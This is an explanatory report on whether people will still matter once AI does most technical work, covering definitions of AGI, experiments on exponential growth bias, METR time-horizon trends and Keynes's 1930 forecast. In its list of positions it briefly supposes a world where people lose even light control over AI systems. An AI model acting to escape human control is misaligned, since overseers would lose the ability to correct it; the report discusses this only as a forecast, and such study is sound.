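# Will humans still matter once AI does most technical work, and how far can anyone forecast it?

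## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Artificial intelligence now does much of the technical work that specialists did themselves a few years ago. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 458* that Claude, the company's AI model, writes most of its code. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in November 2026. According to the article, he found the proof with Claude's help, and it is too long for any human to check. People who follow these systems closely disagree about what will remain for humans to do. Plus Maths' *The end of human mathematics or AI golden age?* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician Ben Green, opening a Royal Society meeting on mathematics and AI, spoke of a possible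 golden age but also warned that "much of what we value is under threat".

This report asks whether people will still affect what gets achieved and decided once AI does most technical work, and how far anyone can know the answer in advance. The two questions belong together because any view of people's future role is a forecast about a world unlike today's. Critics of such forecasts argue that people misjudge steep growth and project the opinions and fears of their own time onto the future.

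Many of the forecasts turn on artificial general intelligence, or AGI: AI able to do all, or nearly all, the cognitive work that people do. Authors set the bar at different heights. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, mean a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks, which could still leave specialists ahead of it in their own fields. Some economists mean machines that do every economically useful task more productively than people, which would leave nobody ahead. For systems well beyond AGI, Genewein and colleagues use the word superintelligence, and there the bar is very high. Such a system would reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. (The date stops the experts from building a superintelligence first and handing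 it the problem.)

### The removal test

A human contribution is pivotal if removing it would change what gets achieved or decided. We can test this by comparing the results of a process that involves both people and AI systems with those of an imagined version in which the people are gone and the AI systems fill the gap as well as they can.

The test has to allow for something else taking over the work when people leave. Otherwise almost anyone with a job would pass, since any task stops if the worker leaves and nothing replaces them. The result also depends on whether one person or a whole group leaves. If one programmer quits and a colleague covers for her, she was replaceable, but programmers as a group may not have been. The question here concerns people as a group.

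A team can work long hours checking documents and still fail the test, if the same documents would have gone out in the same form without the checks. Passing the test doesn't mean that people are helping, either. Clark says that humans often slow down the AI systems at his own company. A reviewer who holds up a release for a week has changed what happens, whether the delay was a safeguard or a waste of time.

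Genewein and colleagues consider using a version of this test to define superintelligence, as a system that performs virtually the same alone as it does together with a large group of humans. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and decide against it, partly because it sets a higher bar than they want. They also think it makes it easy to overlook that people would still be needed to use the system for things people find worthwhile, even if they could add nothing to its thinking. That seems right, and it means the outcome of the test depends on what is compared. Removing the humans might not affect the quality of the answers at all, yet completely change which questions the system works on.

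### Productive, deciding and valued roles

People can matter to a result in different ways, and much of the disagreement comes from running them together.

A productive role is one in which the work would stop or come out worse without people. Plumbers have a productive role because leaking pipes would go unrepaired without them.

People have a deciding role when their choices determine what happens, whoever carries it out, as when a family doctor signs off a course of treatment. The economist Luis Garicano gives this example in DT Next's *Broken Doomsday*. He writes that AI models are as good as the best doctors at detecting many kinds of disease on scans, but that the doctor still signs off the diagnosis, talks to the patient and carries out the treatment plan with the nurses.

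A valued role is one that exists because people want a human to fill it, even if a machine would do the task better. Marathon runners have such a role, since a car could cover the distance in half an hour but wouldn't draw a crowd. Nautilus' *Science After Super Intelligence* pairs the marathon with the mechanical watch, which people still make and buy although cheap electronic watches keep better time.

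One person can hold several of these roles and lose them separately. If software reads scans so well that a doctor's own reading adds nothing, she has lost a productive role. She keeps a deciding role if the treatment still depends on what she and her patient choose, and a valued role if the patient would rather hear bad news from a person. By contrast, a courier whose app picks the parcels, the order and the route has a productive role, because no parcel arrives without him, but he decides almost nothing.

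Garicano would object that the doctor can't leave the diagnosis to the machine alone, since she explains and carries out the treatment well only because she understands the diagnosis. If he is right, people who give up the productive role will eventually decide badly, or only in name. A doctor who approves whatever appears on the screen fails the removal test, because her choices no longer determine anything. We can't tell from the definitions how often this happens.

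The test is hard to apply to valued roles because the answer depends on how the result is defined. If the result of a footrace is covering the distance, cars could do it faster, so the runners were never pivotal. But if the result is a race between people, it can't happen without them. Both definitions are fair, so anyone who claims that humans "still matter" in some field should say which result they mean.

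### Exponential growth and why it may level off

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same factor in each equal period, so each increase is larger than the last. Its doubling time, *T*, is the time it takes to double. After a time *t*, the quantity has multiplied by 2^(*t*/*T*).

A process that doubles every year seems to be failing for most of its duration. City Journal's *Something Like Fire* gives a favourite example of the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil, which uses round figures. The project to read the human genome began in 1990 and was to take 14 years, but he says it had collected only 1 percent halfway through. At the average pace of those seven years, the remaining 99 percent would have taken another 693. If the collected share doubled every year, however, it would go from 1 percent to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and pass 100 in the fourteenth year, on schedule.

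In AI, forecasters most often extend compute in this way, meaning the computing resources available to train or run AI systems. Genewein and colleagues break its growth into three parts. The compute that a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold a year, and spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold. Algorithms also improve, so the same result takes about a third of the compute a year later. Multiplied together, these give an 11.25-fold yearly increase in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold, warning that each factor is uncertain. At tenfold a year, effective compute would double about every three and a half months and grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. AI systems would not necessarily become ten billion times as capable. If each further gain in ability takes a fixed multiple of the compute that the last one took, exponential growth in compute produces only straight-line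 growth in ability. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether ability would grow in a straight line, exponentially or somewhere in between.

Growth like this may level off as resources run short. Spending that rises 2.5-fold a year rises more than nine-thousandfold in ten years, and long before that a company, or a whole economy, runs out of money. Chip factories and power stations take time to build, good training data may run short, and new ideas may get harder to find. As these limits take effect, the growth rate falls and the curve becomes S-shaped. But if AI systems speed up AI research, the growth rate could rise for a while. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bring it down eventually even then, but say that nobody knows at what point. The early part of an S-curve looks almost the same as an exponential, so the data so far do not show where the bend will come.

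### Two claims about forecasting

People who say that nobody can imagine the world after advanced AI are usually making two claims, and one can be true without the other.

One claim is that people underestimate where exponential growth leads, usually by reasoning as if it were closer to a straight line. Psychologists call this exponential growth bias. In Kurzweil's version, as reported by City Journal, nearly all forecasters assume that the next decade will bring roughly as much progress as the last. The claim is about how people project growth, and it doesn't imply that the growth will continue. Someone who expects little progress in the next ten years because she thinks the chip supply will run out may be wrong, but she isn't showing this bias.

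The other claim is that people who accept the curve imagine the new technology at full strength but leave the rest of the world as it is today. This report calls that projection, meaning forecasting the future with the tastes, institutions, worries or hopes of the present left in place, even though the forecast change would alter them. Clark challenges this habit by listing what he expects of AI over the next few years and then asking his audience to tell him how the world stays normal.

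A father might be convinced that within ten years AI will do all legal work better than any lawyer, and still lie awake worrying about whether his daughter will get into a good law firm. He may be exactly right about the technology, but he has not asked whether law firms would still exist, or what people would live on if most of them could not earn a wage by thinking.

The same objection applies to hopes. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, describes people in Silicon Valley who expect AI to replace everything they do within a few years and who therefore try to get rich before their skills lose their value. The plan makes sense if money will still buy roughly what it buys now, under similar property and tax rules. That may happen, but these people predict a complete change in work while assuming that the rules of ownership will stay the same, because those are the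 rules they know. The fear of being useless deserves the same scrutiny, since it is shaped by a society in which a person's status depends heavily on paid work.

Fear can also change the date a forecaster gives. VentureBeat's *Why are AI predictions so terrible*, an older article, suggests that researchers who are asked when AI will take over all jobs, including their own, find the thought so unpleasant that they put it fifty years off. It also blames people's difficulty in understanding exponential growth. Both explanations predict dates that are too late, which is one reason people confuse them, but the remedies differ. Someone who extended a curve as a straight line can redo the calculation, but no calculation will correct a forecast that wrongly assumes law firms will survive. Assumptions of this kind are sometimes right, as they would have been for a forecaster who predicted the car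 and expected people to keep running foot races.

### The main positions

Five answers to the question about people's place recur, and they differ over which of the three roles survive.

- People stay essential: Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argues that AI will greatly amplify what people can do, unless and until some break with the past, such as AI systems that improve themselves, makes its future effects unlike its past ones.
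- People keep working but growth does not need them: there would still be jobs, since leaving people idle is a waste, yet the economy would grow about as fast if everybody stopped.
- People keep only authority: machines do the work, while people choose the aims and answer for the outcome.
- People lose authority as well: Clark already expects a world shaped more and more by "machines that we only lightly control", and on this view even the light control goes.
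- Nobody can say: Genewein and colleagues hold that no reliable forecast is possible today of how quickly AI will become more capable or where the ceiling lies.

Much of the disagreement between Narayanan and Clark is about the exception in Narayanan's position. Clark said in May 2026 that an AI system able to develop its own successor could arrive within two years, which is the kind of break Narayanan allows for. They would still disagree about its effects if it came. Narayanan takes self-improvement seriously but argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, whereas Clark thinks such a system would utterly transform the economy.

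The argument that nobody can say whether humans will still matter rests partly on how growth compounds. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it multiplies by ten billion in ten years; if it grows fivefold, it multiplies by about ten million. A factor of two in the yearly rate, which is well within the uncertainty that Genewein and colleagues admit, becomes a factor of about a thousand. This is a strong reason to distrust any single figure for the AI of 2036, but a weaker reason to give up on every question about people's place in that world. Some answers, such as whether crowds will still turn out to watch a marathon, hardly depend on the figure.

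## Experiments on how people judge exponential growth and future change

The belief that people misjudge exponential growth rests on about fifty years of experiments. Most of them used tasks with a right answer, so we can measure the error and see what reduces it.

### Continuing a series of numbers

In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people the values of an index for several successive years and asked for its value some years later. For example, given the series 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, people had to guess, without calculating, what the index would be after another five years if the growth continued.

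The correct answer is 22,026, because each number is about 2.7 times the one before, and five more steps multiply 148 by nearly 150. Ninety percent of the subjects gave less than half the correct figure, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it.

Two years later, Timmers and Wagenaar summed up these answers in a formula in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*. If a series grows by the factor e^*b* each year (e is about 2.718), people continue it as though the factor were *α*e^(*βb*). *β* is the share of the growth rate they perceive. For most people it was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and only 0.04 when they saw a graph. The multiplier *α* varies from person to person and seems to reflect how large a number someone is willing to write down. In the series above, *b* is 1, and the last column here shows how a person with a *β* of 0.20 and an *α* of 1 would continue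 it.

| Years ahead | Correct value | Straight line (adding 93 a year, the latest increase) | Intuitive answer according to the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 403 | 241 | 181 |
| 2 | 1,097 | 334 | 221 |
| 3 | 2,981 | 427 | 270 |
| 4 | 8,103 | 520 | 330 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 613 | 403 |

This person's forecast for five years ahead is the value the index actually reaches after one year. The forecast is even lower than a straight-line projection, so "people think linearly" describes the mistake only roughly.

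In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and treats it as a case of experienced researchers underestimating exponential dynamics themselves. Its exact percentages therefore call for some caution, but the general finding doesn't depend on them, because other researchers have since found underestimation with quite different tasks.

Timmers and Wagenaar also found that people make smaller errors when they see a falling series instead of a rising one. Rising prices, for instance, can be shown as the shrinking number of litres of petrol that a dollar buys. Thirty-five students in Utrecht had 30 seconds for each of 21 falling series and were told to rely on intuition, not mathematical rules. Among those who had to predict a later value, the median *β* rose to between 0.54 and 0.65, and the best quarter answered about correctly. Timmers and Wagenaar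 argue that people begin guessing in the right region because a falling series shows its large numbers at the start and cannot go below zero. Showing people a longer run of data doesn't help, as Wagenaar and Timmers (1978) reported in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points*.

### Loans and infections

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, looked for the same error in people's finances. They used household surveys from the 1970s and 1980s in which interviewers asked people to imagine paying off a $1,000 purchase in twelve monthly instalments. Respondents estimated the total repayment, including all charges, and then the interest rate it implied.

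If someone borrows $1,000 and expects to repay $1,200 in monthly installments over a year, 20 percent seems like the obvious interest rate. The true annual rate is about 35 percent, because the borrower pays off part of the loan every month and owes the full $1,000 only at the start. Replacing the compound-growth term in the loan formula with a straight line gives exactly 20 percent, but a person who forgets that the debt shrinks gets the same answer without thinking about compounding. Asking people for the rate therefore measures exponential growth bias only indirectly.

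Households that made larger errors borrowed more, saved less and preferred shorter loans, even after Stango and Zinman controlled for many other characteristics. Levy and Tasoff (2015), summarizing these results in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption*, note that these households also had lower net worth, though their long-term debt relative to income was no different. These are correlations, and people who misjudge interest rates may differ from others in ways the surveys missed. Still, the more biased households gained more from financial advice, as one would expect if the error was costing them money.

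The coronavirus pandemic let researchers test the bias on growth that people were living through. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies with American participants, run in the second half of March 2020. In one, people estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. On average they guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so their curve was almost straight and understated the growth by 45.7 percent. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Lammers and colleagues connect this difference with President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus, so what people had heard may have mattered as well as how they reason about numbers.

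Lammers and colleagues gave one randomly chosen group a short warning that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that US cases kept doubling every three days. This group drew a more realistic curve than people who had read no warning, though it was still too flat, and supported social distancing more.

In another of the studies, participants learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then estimated the number 15 days ahead. Those who first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, gave final estimates 173 percent higher than those who guessed directly. The intermediate guesses work because they split a 32-fold increase into five doublings, each of which is easy to calculate.

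A participant who correctly multiplied by 32 would still have forecast far too many cases, because reported US cases stopped doubling every three days within weeks. The study compared two ways of guessing, and neither group had to judge how long the doubling would last.

People's estimates also depend on how the growth is stated. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked participants about an outbreak whose correct answers correspond to 974 cases growing for 30 days. One group read that cases grew 26 percent a day, which gives a total of 999,253. Their median guess was 15,000, as if cases had doubled about four times instead of ten. Another group read that cases doubled every three days, which is almost the same speed, and their median guess was 256,000, about two doublings short. Each group had just over a hundred people, and Schonger and Sele classed 90 percent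 of the first group and 67 percent of the second as biased. When growth was much slower, with cases doubling every eight days, the median guess was slightly too high.

Knowing that people underestimate exponential growth doesn't protect them from doing it themselves. In an earlier experiment, *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020), Schonger and Sele asked participants to predict how others would do on the fast-growth question. Depending on how the question stated the growth, 83 or 91 percent expected others to guess too low, but the participants then showed the same bias themselves. Cordes, Foltice and Langer (2019), in *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, found that people strongly overrate the accuracy of their own answers even when money is at stake. They also point out that a pocket calculator can correct people's arithmetic but can't help those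 who have misunderstood what to calculate.

Mathematical training seems to help people judge exponential growth. In *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. Participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves. The error was smaller for those who knew more mathematics. It also shrank when the points lay exactly on the curve, and when the vertical axis was logarithmic, so that equal distances stood for equal multiples. However, *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*, a plan for a systematic review, cites earlier work in which people with an advanced mathematical education still made the mistake.

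### Imagining oneself changed

All these tasks concern the size of a quantity. Foreseeing how one will feel in changed circumstances is a different skill, and the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin proposed a simple model of how it goes wrong in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003). They suggest that people understand which way their tastes will change but underestimate by how much:

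predicted satisfaction = (1 − *w*) × *u*(*c*, *s*) + *w* × *u*(*c*, *s*′)

Here *u*(*c*, *s*) is the satisfaction a person will actually get from *c* in the future state *s*, *s*′ is the person's current state, and *w* lies between 0 and 1. People foresee their future tastes perfectly when *w* = 0 and assume their tastes won't change when *w* = 1. If a sandwich is worth 8 to a man when he is hungry and 2 after lunch, then with *w* = 1/2 he will predict, while hungry, that a sandwich after lunch will be worth 5, and he will buy too much.

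Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked office workers to choose a snack for the following week. Among those who would receive it just after lunch, 42 percent of the workers who were hungry when they chose picked something unhealthy, compared with 26 percent of those who were full. The hungry workers chose based on their appetite at that moment.

The office workers in the snack experiment misjudged the difference between being hungry and being full, even though they had experienced both thousands of times. No one has yet lived in an economy where AI does most of the technical work, but the experiment doesn't establish that people's errors about it would be far larger.

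Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied longer periods in *The End of History Illusion* (2013), with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much their personality, values or preferences had changed over the past ten years, and others predicted how much these would change over the next ten. People of any age expected less change than people ten years older remembered. In a smaller study, participants would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band of ten years ago play now.

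One weakness is that the study compared some people's predictions with other people's memories, and memory may exaggerate change. Quoidbach and colleagues answered with data from a long-running American survey that had measured the same adults' personalities about ten years apart. The measured changes were close to those remembered in their own study and larger than those predicted. This is a good reply for personality, but it doesn't cover values or tastes.

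Some of the measured gap may also be ordinary uncertainty. A moderately sociable woman may be sure that she will change over ten years without knowing whether she will become more or less outgoing. If she has to give a single figure for her future sociability, her best guess is roughly today's figure, so she appears to predict no change even though she expects to change. Asking whether her favourite band will still be her favourite avoids part of this problem, because she can predict a change without naming the new favourite.

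The evidence that people expect their current tastes to last is therefore fairly good. It gives less support to the broader complaint that forecasters assume today's institutions will last, since no participant in these studies had to imagine a world without law firms or with different property rules. The error can also make people either too pessimistic or too optimistic about their own future. A programmer who dreads life without paid work may adapt better than he expects, while someone looking forward to thirty years of sailing may be tired of it by the third year.

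### From the laboratory to AI forecasts

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have directly tested whether exponential growth bias affects how people judge AI progress. People who write about AI mostly assume that it does. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) describes a forecast that AI and research will accelerate each other by 2027, then repeats the physicist Albert Bartlett's remark that humanity's greatest weakness is its inability to understand the exponential function. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI as possibly "another example of humanity not understanding the exponential function". Neither paper tests whether the bias explains anyone's view of AI.

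The laboratory results apply only partly to AI, because an experimenter knows how an exponential series continues, while nobody knows how AI progress will continue, and the shape of its curve is disputed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR found that the horizon at a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to 15 of the leading models in METR's data and put its inflection point, after which the yearly increases get smaller, at 6 June 2025.

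By Ge and colleagues' measure, the S-curve fits much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340, though they acknowledge that the two figures are not directly comparable. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a rise from one minute to two counts as much as a rise from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the horizons themselves, so the newest and longest ones influence the fit most.

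Later measurements went against the S-curve of Ge and colleagues. A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, METR (January 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out two months after the supposed inflection, a horizon of 214 minutes. That would put the ceiling at about seven hours or less. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR (May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR had changed its set of tasks after collecting the data that Ge and colleagues used, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but neither fact easily explains so wide a gap.

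Exponential growth bias doesn't explain any mistake Ge and colleagues made about the curve, because they understood exponential growth, compared it with an alternative and called both plausible. Their note also argues that if overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own S-curve, the total can look exponential until the last of them levels off. Growth then continues only as long as new breakthroughs arrive. The later figures don't refute this argument. When they separated the models' basic abilities from the gains from training them to reason step by step, the curve for the reasoning gains had its inflection point in June 2026, a year later than the simple curve's.

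Forecasters also disagree about what is growing. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* takes a seven-month doubling in the length of certain tasks AI can finish to mean that AI becomes more than three times as capable every year, and will be about 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4 by 2030. A system that can finish a three-hour task instead of a one-hour task has clearly improved, but calling it "three times as capable" is a choice of label. The paper adds that it remains to be seen whether the trend holds for real-world tasks.

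Timmers and Wagenaar told their students not to use mathematical rules, whereas professional AI forecasters fit curves with software and often plot them on a logarithmic axis. Exponential growth appears as a straight line on that axis, and Ciccione and colleagues found that people extend straight lines well. This removes the usual error of underestimating growth, but makes it easier to overestimate growth that is about to slow. Exponential growth bias therefore better explains why a minister or a newspaper reader was surprised than why a professional modeller expects a slowdown. Experts who answer a survey without preparation probably fall somewhere in between.

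Some of the low guesses in the laboratory may come from a sensible habit. Most things that grow exponentially for a while eventually level off, as epidemics do, and people who have learned this will lower their estimates. This counts as an error when the experimenter has decided that the growth continues, but it may be right outside the laboratory.

The experiments show which way an unaided guess is likely to err if growth continues, so anyone who has only guessed has good reason to calculate the result. They don't refute a sceptic who has done the calculation and still expects a slowdown. Citing them against her would prove as little as her replying that enthusiasts are prone to overconfidence.

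An experiment on AI could distinguish people who miscalculate exponential growth from people who expect it to slow. Suppose that AI systems can manage one-hour tasks today. Researchers would ask people what length of task the systems will manage in two years, and then what the answer would be if the length kept doubling every seven months. The correct answer to the second question is about 11 hours. Someone who answers three hours to both questions has miscalculated, while someone who answers three hours to the first and 11 to the second can do the arithmetic but expects slower growth. Her forecast can't be checked until the two years have passed.

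## Keynes's 1930 forecast of life after a century of growth

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes projected exponential economic growth a hundred years ahead and asked how people would live then. He got the growth about right, so the essay is a rare test of how well someone can forecast the lives that follow from it.

Keynes made his optimistic forecast during a slump. Lee Ohanian, one of the economists who reassess the essay in Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes* (2008), calculates that British output per person was then more than 20 percent below its long-run trend. He thought the slump was temporary, and so was the "technological unemployment" that arises when machines save labour faster than people find new uses for it.

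### What Keynes expected

Keynes predicted that the standard of life in "progressive countries", by which he meant roughly Europe and North America, would be four to eight times higher in a hundred years. He divided human needs into absolute needs, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative needs, which we feel only because satisfying them makes us feel superior. He granted that relative needs may have no limit, but expected people to satisfy the absolute ones and devote their energies to other things.

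Little work would then remain. Keynes suggested sharing it out in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week, largely because he thought people had been bred over countless generations to work and would be discontented without any.

He expected morals to change too. People would come to see the love of money for its own sake as "a somewhat disgusting morbidity", a matter for specialists in mental disease. But he thought greed would have to drive growth for at least another hundred years first, so this change isn't due yet.

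Keynes worried that people would lose their purpose. If evolution made us for the struggle to survive, he reasoned, winning it would take away our traditional purpose, and our lasting problem would be how to live well with free time. He thought most of the idle rich of his day had failed "disastrously" at this.

### The arithmetic and the record

A fourfold rise in living standards over a century requires a yearly growth rate *g* of 1.4 percent, the solution to (1 + *g*)^100 = 4. An eightfold rise requires 2.1 percent. Living standards would double every 50 years in the first case and every 33 in the second.

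Keynes assumed that capital would grow at 2 percent a year and technical efficiency at a little over 1 percent. Robert Solow, a later growth theorist, checks these figures in Pecchi and Piga's volume and finds them consistent, since output growing at 1.7 percent a year with a constant population would multiply 5.4 times in a century. But he notes that each addition to capital tends to yield less than the last, so capital could probably not have kept growing at 2 percent for a century unless technology improved faster than Keynes assumed.

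*The 15-Hour Week* (Crafts, 2021) compares British incomes and men's working hours in 1931 with those in 2011. *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* (Friedman, 2015) makes a similar comparison for the United States, up to 2012 or 2013.

| | Around 1930 | Later figure | Keynes's forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| British output per person (1931 = 1) | 1 | 5.15 (2011) | 4 to 8 |
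| US output per person (1929 = 1) | 1 | on course in 2015 for about 8 by 2029 | 4 to 8 |
| British men's weekly hours, averaged over the year | 48 | 35 (2011) | 15 |
| US average working week, in hours | 47 | 38.5 (2012) | 15 |

British output per person grew by about 2.1 percent a year over those eighty years, the top of Keynes's range. Even with no growth after 2011, Britain would finish the century within that range. The American working week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930 and just under 39 in 1970. The decline then stopped, and the working week was the same length in 2012 as in 1980.

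Some of the forecast's success was luck. Keynes assumed "no important wars and no important increase in population", but the Second World War and a population boom followed. Ohanian adds that Keynes underrated the damage bad economic policies could do, and that his forecast came true partly because governments later dropped the worst of those policies.

Keynes's error about working hours looks smaller over a whole life. Crafts calculates that a 20-year-old British man in 2011 could expect 58 percent more hours away from paid work than one in 1931, mainly because expected retirement had grown from under five years to more than sixteen. Keynes made no lifetime forecast, but Crafts constructs one from the fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the life expectancy that experts foresaw in the 1930s. The result is a 53 percent rise, less than the actual 58 percent.

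But part of the extra time went on housework and other unpaid work. Leisure itself rose by about 42 percent, against roughly 56 percent in the reconstructed forecast, though the figure for 1931 housework is an educated guess. Men in 2011 could still expect to spend 23 percent of their waking adult lives in paid work, nearly double the 12 percent the forecast implies. These figures leave out women. The share of married British women with jobs rose from about 10 percent in 1931 to 49 percent in 1971, which Keynes almost certainly did not expect.

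Longer retirement may have kept the working week long, because it's hard to save enough for it on fifteen hours' work a week. A man who reached 65 in 2011 could expect to live another 18 years, compared with 11 in 1931, so he needed about 1.6 times the savings to live equally well.

### Why people kept working

Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. It makes people richer, so they can afford to work less, but each hour off also costs them more in lost wages. Economists call these the income effect and the substitution effect. Gary Becker and Luis Rayo argue in Pecchi and Piga's volume that Keynes considered only the income effect.

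In the simplest textbook model, which economists call Cobb-Douglas, the two effects cancel out. Suppose a person has *T* waking hours a week and earns a wage *w* per hour, with an unearned income *v* from land or shares. If *a* is the weight, between 0 and 1, that he gives to goods as against free time, he will choose to work

hours = *aT* − (1 − *a*) × *v*/*w*

With no unearned income, the second term is zero, so hours don't depend on the wage. A man with 112 waking hours and an *a* of 0.4 works about 45 hours a week whether he earns £1 an hour or £8. Give him an unearned income worth 50 hours' pay and he works just under 15. Becker and Rayo think this is how Keynes went wrong. He took English gentlemen, who lived off property, as a preview of everyone's future, but people in that future would have to earn their high incomes.

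The model can't be the whole explanation, since hours fell for a century before 1930 while wages rose. Becker and Rayo claim only that it fits reasonably well after about 1960. Still, the model shows that growth alone doesn't imply a short working week.

Ohanian came closer to Keynes's figure with a different model, in which households have a "bliss point", a level of consumption beyond which they want nothing more. He fitted the model to American working hours in 1889 and 1929. In it, hours fall 54 percent by 2029, not far from the two-thirds Keynes expected. So Keynes's forecast was reasonable if people's wants have a limit that economic growth can reach.

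The obvious reason to doubt that material wants run out is that new goods keep appearing. Becker and Rayo list washing machines, television, computers and mobile phones, and add medical care, for which they see no natural limit to demand. Some new goods also become hard to do without. Friedman points out that nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and that going without one today means being cut off. But he also notes that new goods could explain why working hours stopped falling around 1970 only if they began to appear faster then, and nobody has shown that they did.

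Status competition is a related explanation, though Keynes thought it a small part of what people want. Robert Frank, also in *Revisiting Keynes*, replies that comparison shapes demand even among people with no wish to outdo anyone. A driver who wants a quiet, responsive car judges it by the other cars on the road, and the five-year-old model he is bored with would have astonished people in 1935. More seriously, parents who want a good school bid for houses near one, yet half of all children must attend schools in the bottom half, however much everybody earns. If many needs are like this, growth can't satisfy them. Frank explains convincingly why people keep wanting more, but he relies mostly on examples, and we can't tell from them how many hours of work the competition adds.

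People may also like working more than Keynes supposed. Richard Freeman cites surveys in which unemployment lowers people's reported happiness by more than the loss of income would explain, and observes that many people make friends and meet partners at work. Jobs have also become more pleasant. Friedman reports that nearly half of American workers in 1870 were farmers or farm labourers, while more than a third are now professionals or managers. But this shift was well under way before 1970, while hours were still falling. Keynes had also allowed for a need to work, so the disagreement is over whether three hours a day would be enough. Many people retire when they can afford to, which suggests that the attraction of work has limits for them.

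Friedman's preferred explanation is that most families never received the growth Keynes forecast. After inflation, median US family income grew 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but only 0.3 percent a year from then until 2012, as a larger share of the gains went to the people at the top. At the average rate for the whole period, the median would grow to about three and a half times its starting level in a century, below Keynes's range. On this view, Keynes was also wrong about living standards, at least for the typical family.

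This explanation fits the timing best, because the working week stopped shrinking just as median income stalled. But if the week had kept shrinking as fast as it did between 1930 and 1970, it would still be about 27 hours in 2030, so unequal gains could explain only about half of the error in Keynes's forecast.

A bigger difficulty is that the people who gained most from growth did not cut their hours the most, which they should have done if growth makes people work less. Crafts finds that in Britain, highly educated men did less paid work than the least educated in 1974 but slightly more in 2014. Freeman describes the same reversal in America, where the "workaholic rich" replaced the idle rich. He suggests that inequality encourages long hours, because a promotion is worth more when pay differs widely between ranks.

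Europe's experience suggests that institutions mattered as well, because countries with similar technology ended up with very different working weeks. Fabrizio Zilibotti reports in Pecchi and Piga's book that the British, French and Germans worked 5 to 10 percent more than Americans in the mid-1970s, but only 70 to 75 percent as much by about 2000. Output per hour rose faster in France than in the United States over roughly the same period, and the French took much of the gain as free time. Economists disagree about the reason. Edward Prescott points to taxes on wages, Olivier Blanchard to a preference for leisure, and Freeman to unions and labour law.

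### How much the case proves

Keynes could forecast income without knowing what people would buy, because total output adds up all their choices. To forecast working hours, he also needed to know whether people's wants would run out, who would receive the gains, and what taxes, unions and pensions would look like, none of which he could infer from his growth rate. He expected the appetite for income to fade, but left out most of the new things people would want to spend it on. This is not simply the error that projection bias would lead us to expect, which is to assume that tastes will stay the same.

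Some behaviour can still be predicted, and Keynes would have done better to extend the past trend in working hours than to reason from a theory of human needs. Ohanian notes that American hours per head fell about 10 percent between 1889 and 1929, and that the same rate of decline would have cut them by another 23 percent by 2029. That would reduce the 47-hour week to about 36 hours, which is much closer to the outcome than Keynes's fifteen. The match is rough, since hours per head also depend on how many people have jobs.

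One case chosen after the fact proves little. Keynes's essay is famous partly because its income forecast was strikingly right and its forecast of working hours strikingly wrong, and unremarkable correct forecasts don't attract books of commentary. The income forecast was also easier to get right, because Keynes gave a range whose top was twice its bottom, but a single figure for hours. The essay shows that someone can forecast growth well and behaviour badly, but not how often that happens.

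Keynes's forecast is also a poor guide to a world that hardly needs human labour. He expected machines to do most of the work, yet assumed that a few hours of work would still earn a good living. Solow doubts this, arguing that if an extra hour of work adds almost nothing to output, employers will pay almost nothing for it and most income will go to the owners of capital. Friedman recounts that the economist James Meade feared something similar in 1965, with a few people running the automated industries and the rest forming "an immiserized proletariat of butlers, footmen, kitchen maids".

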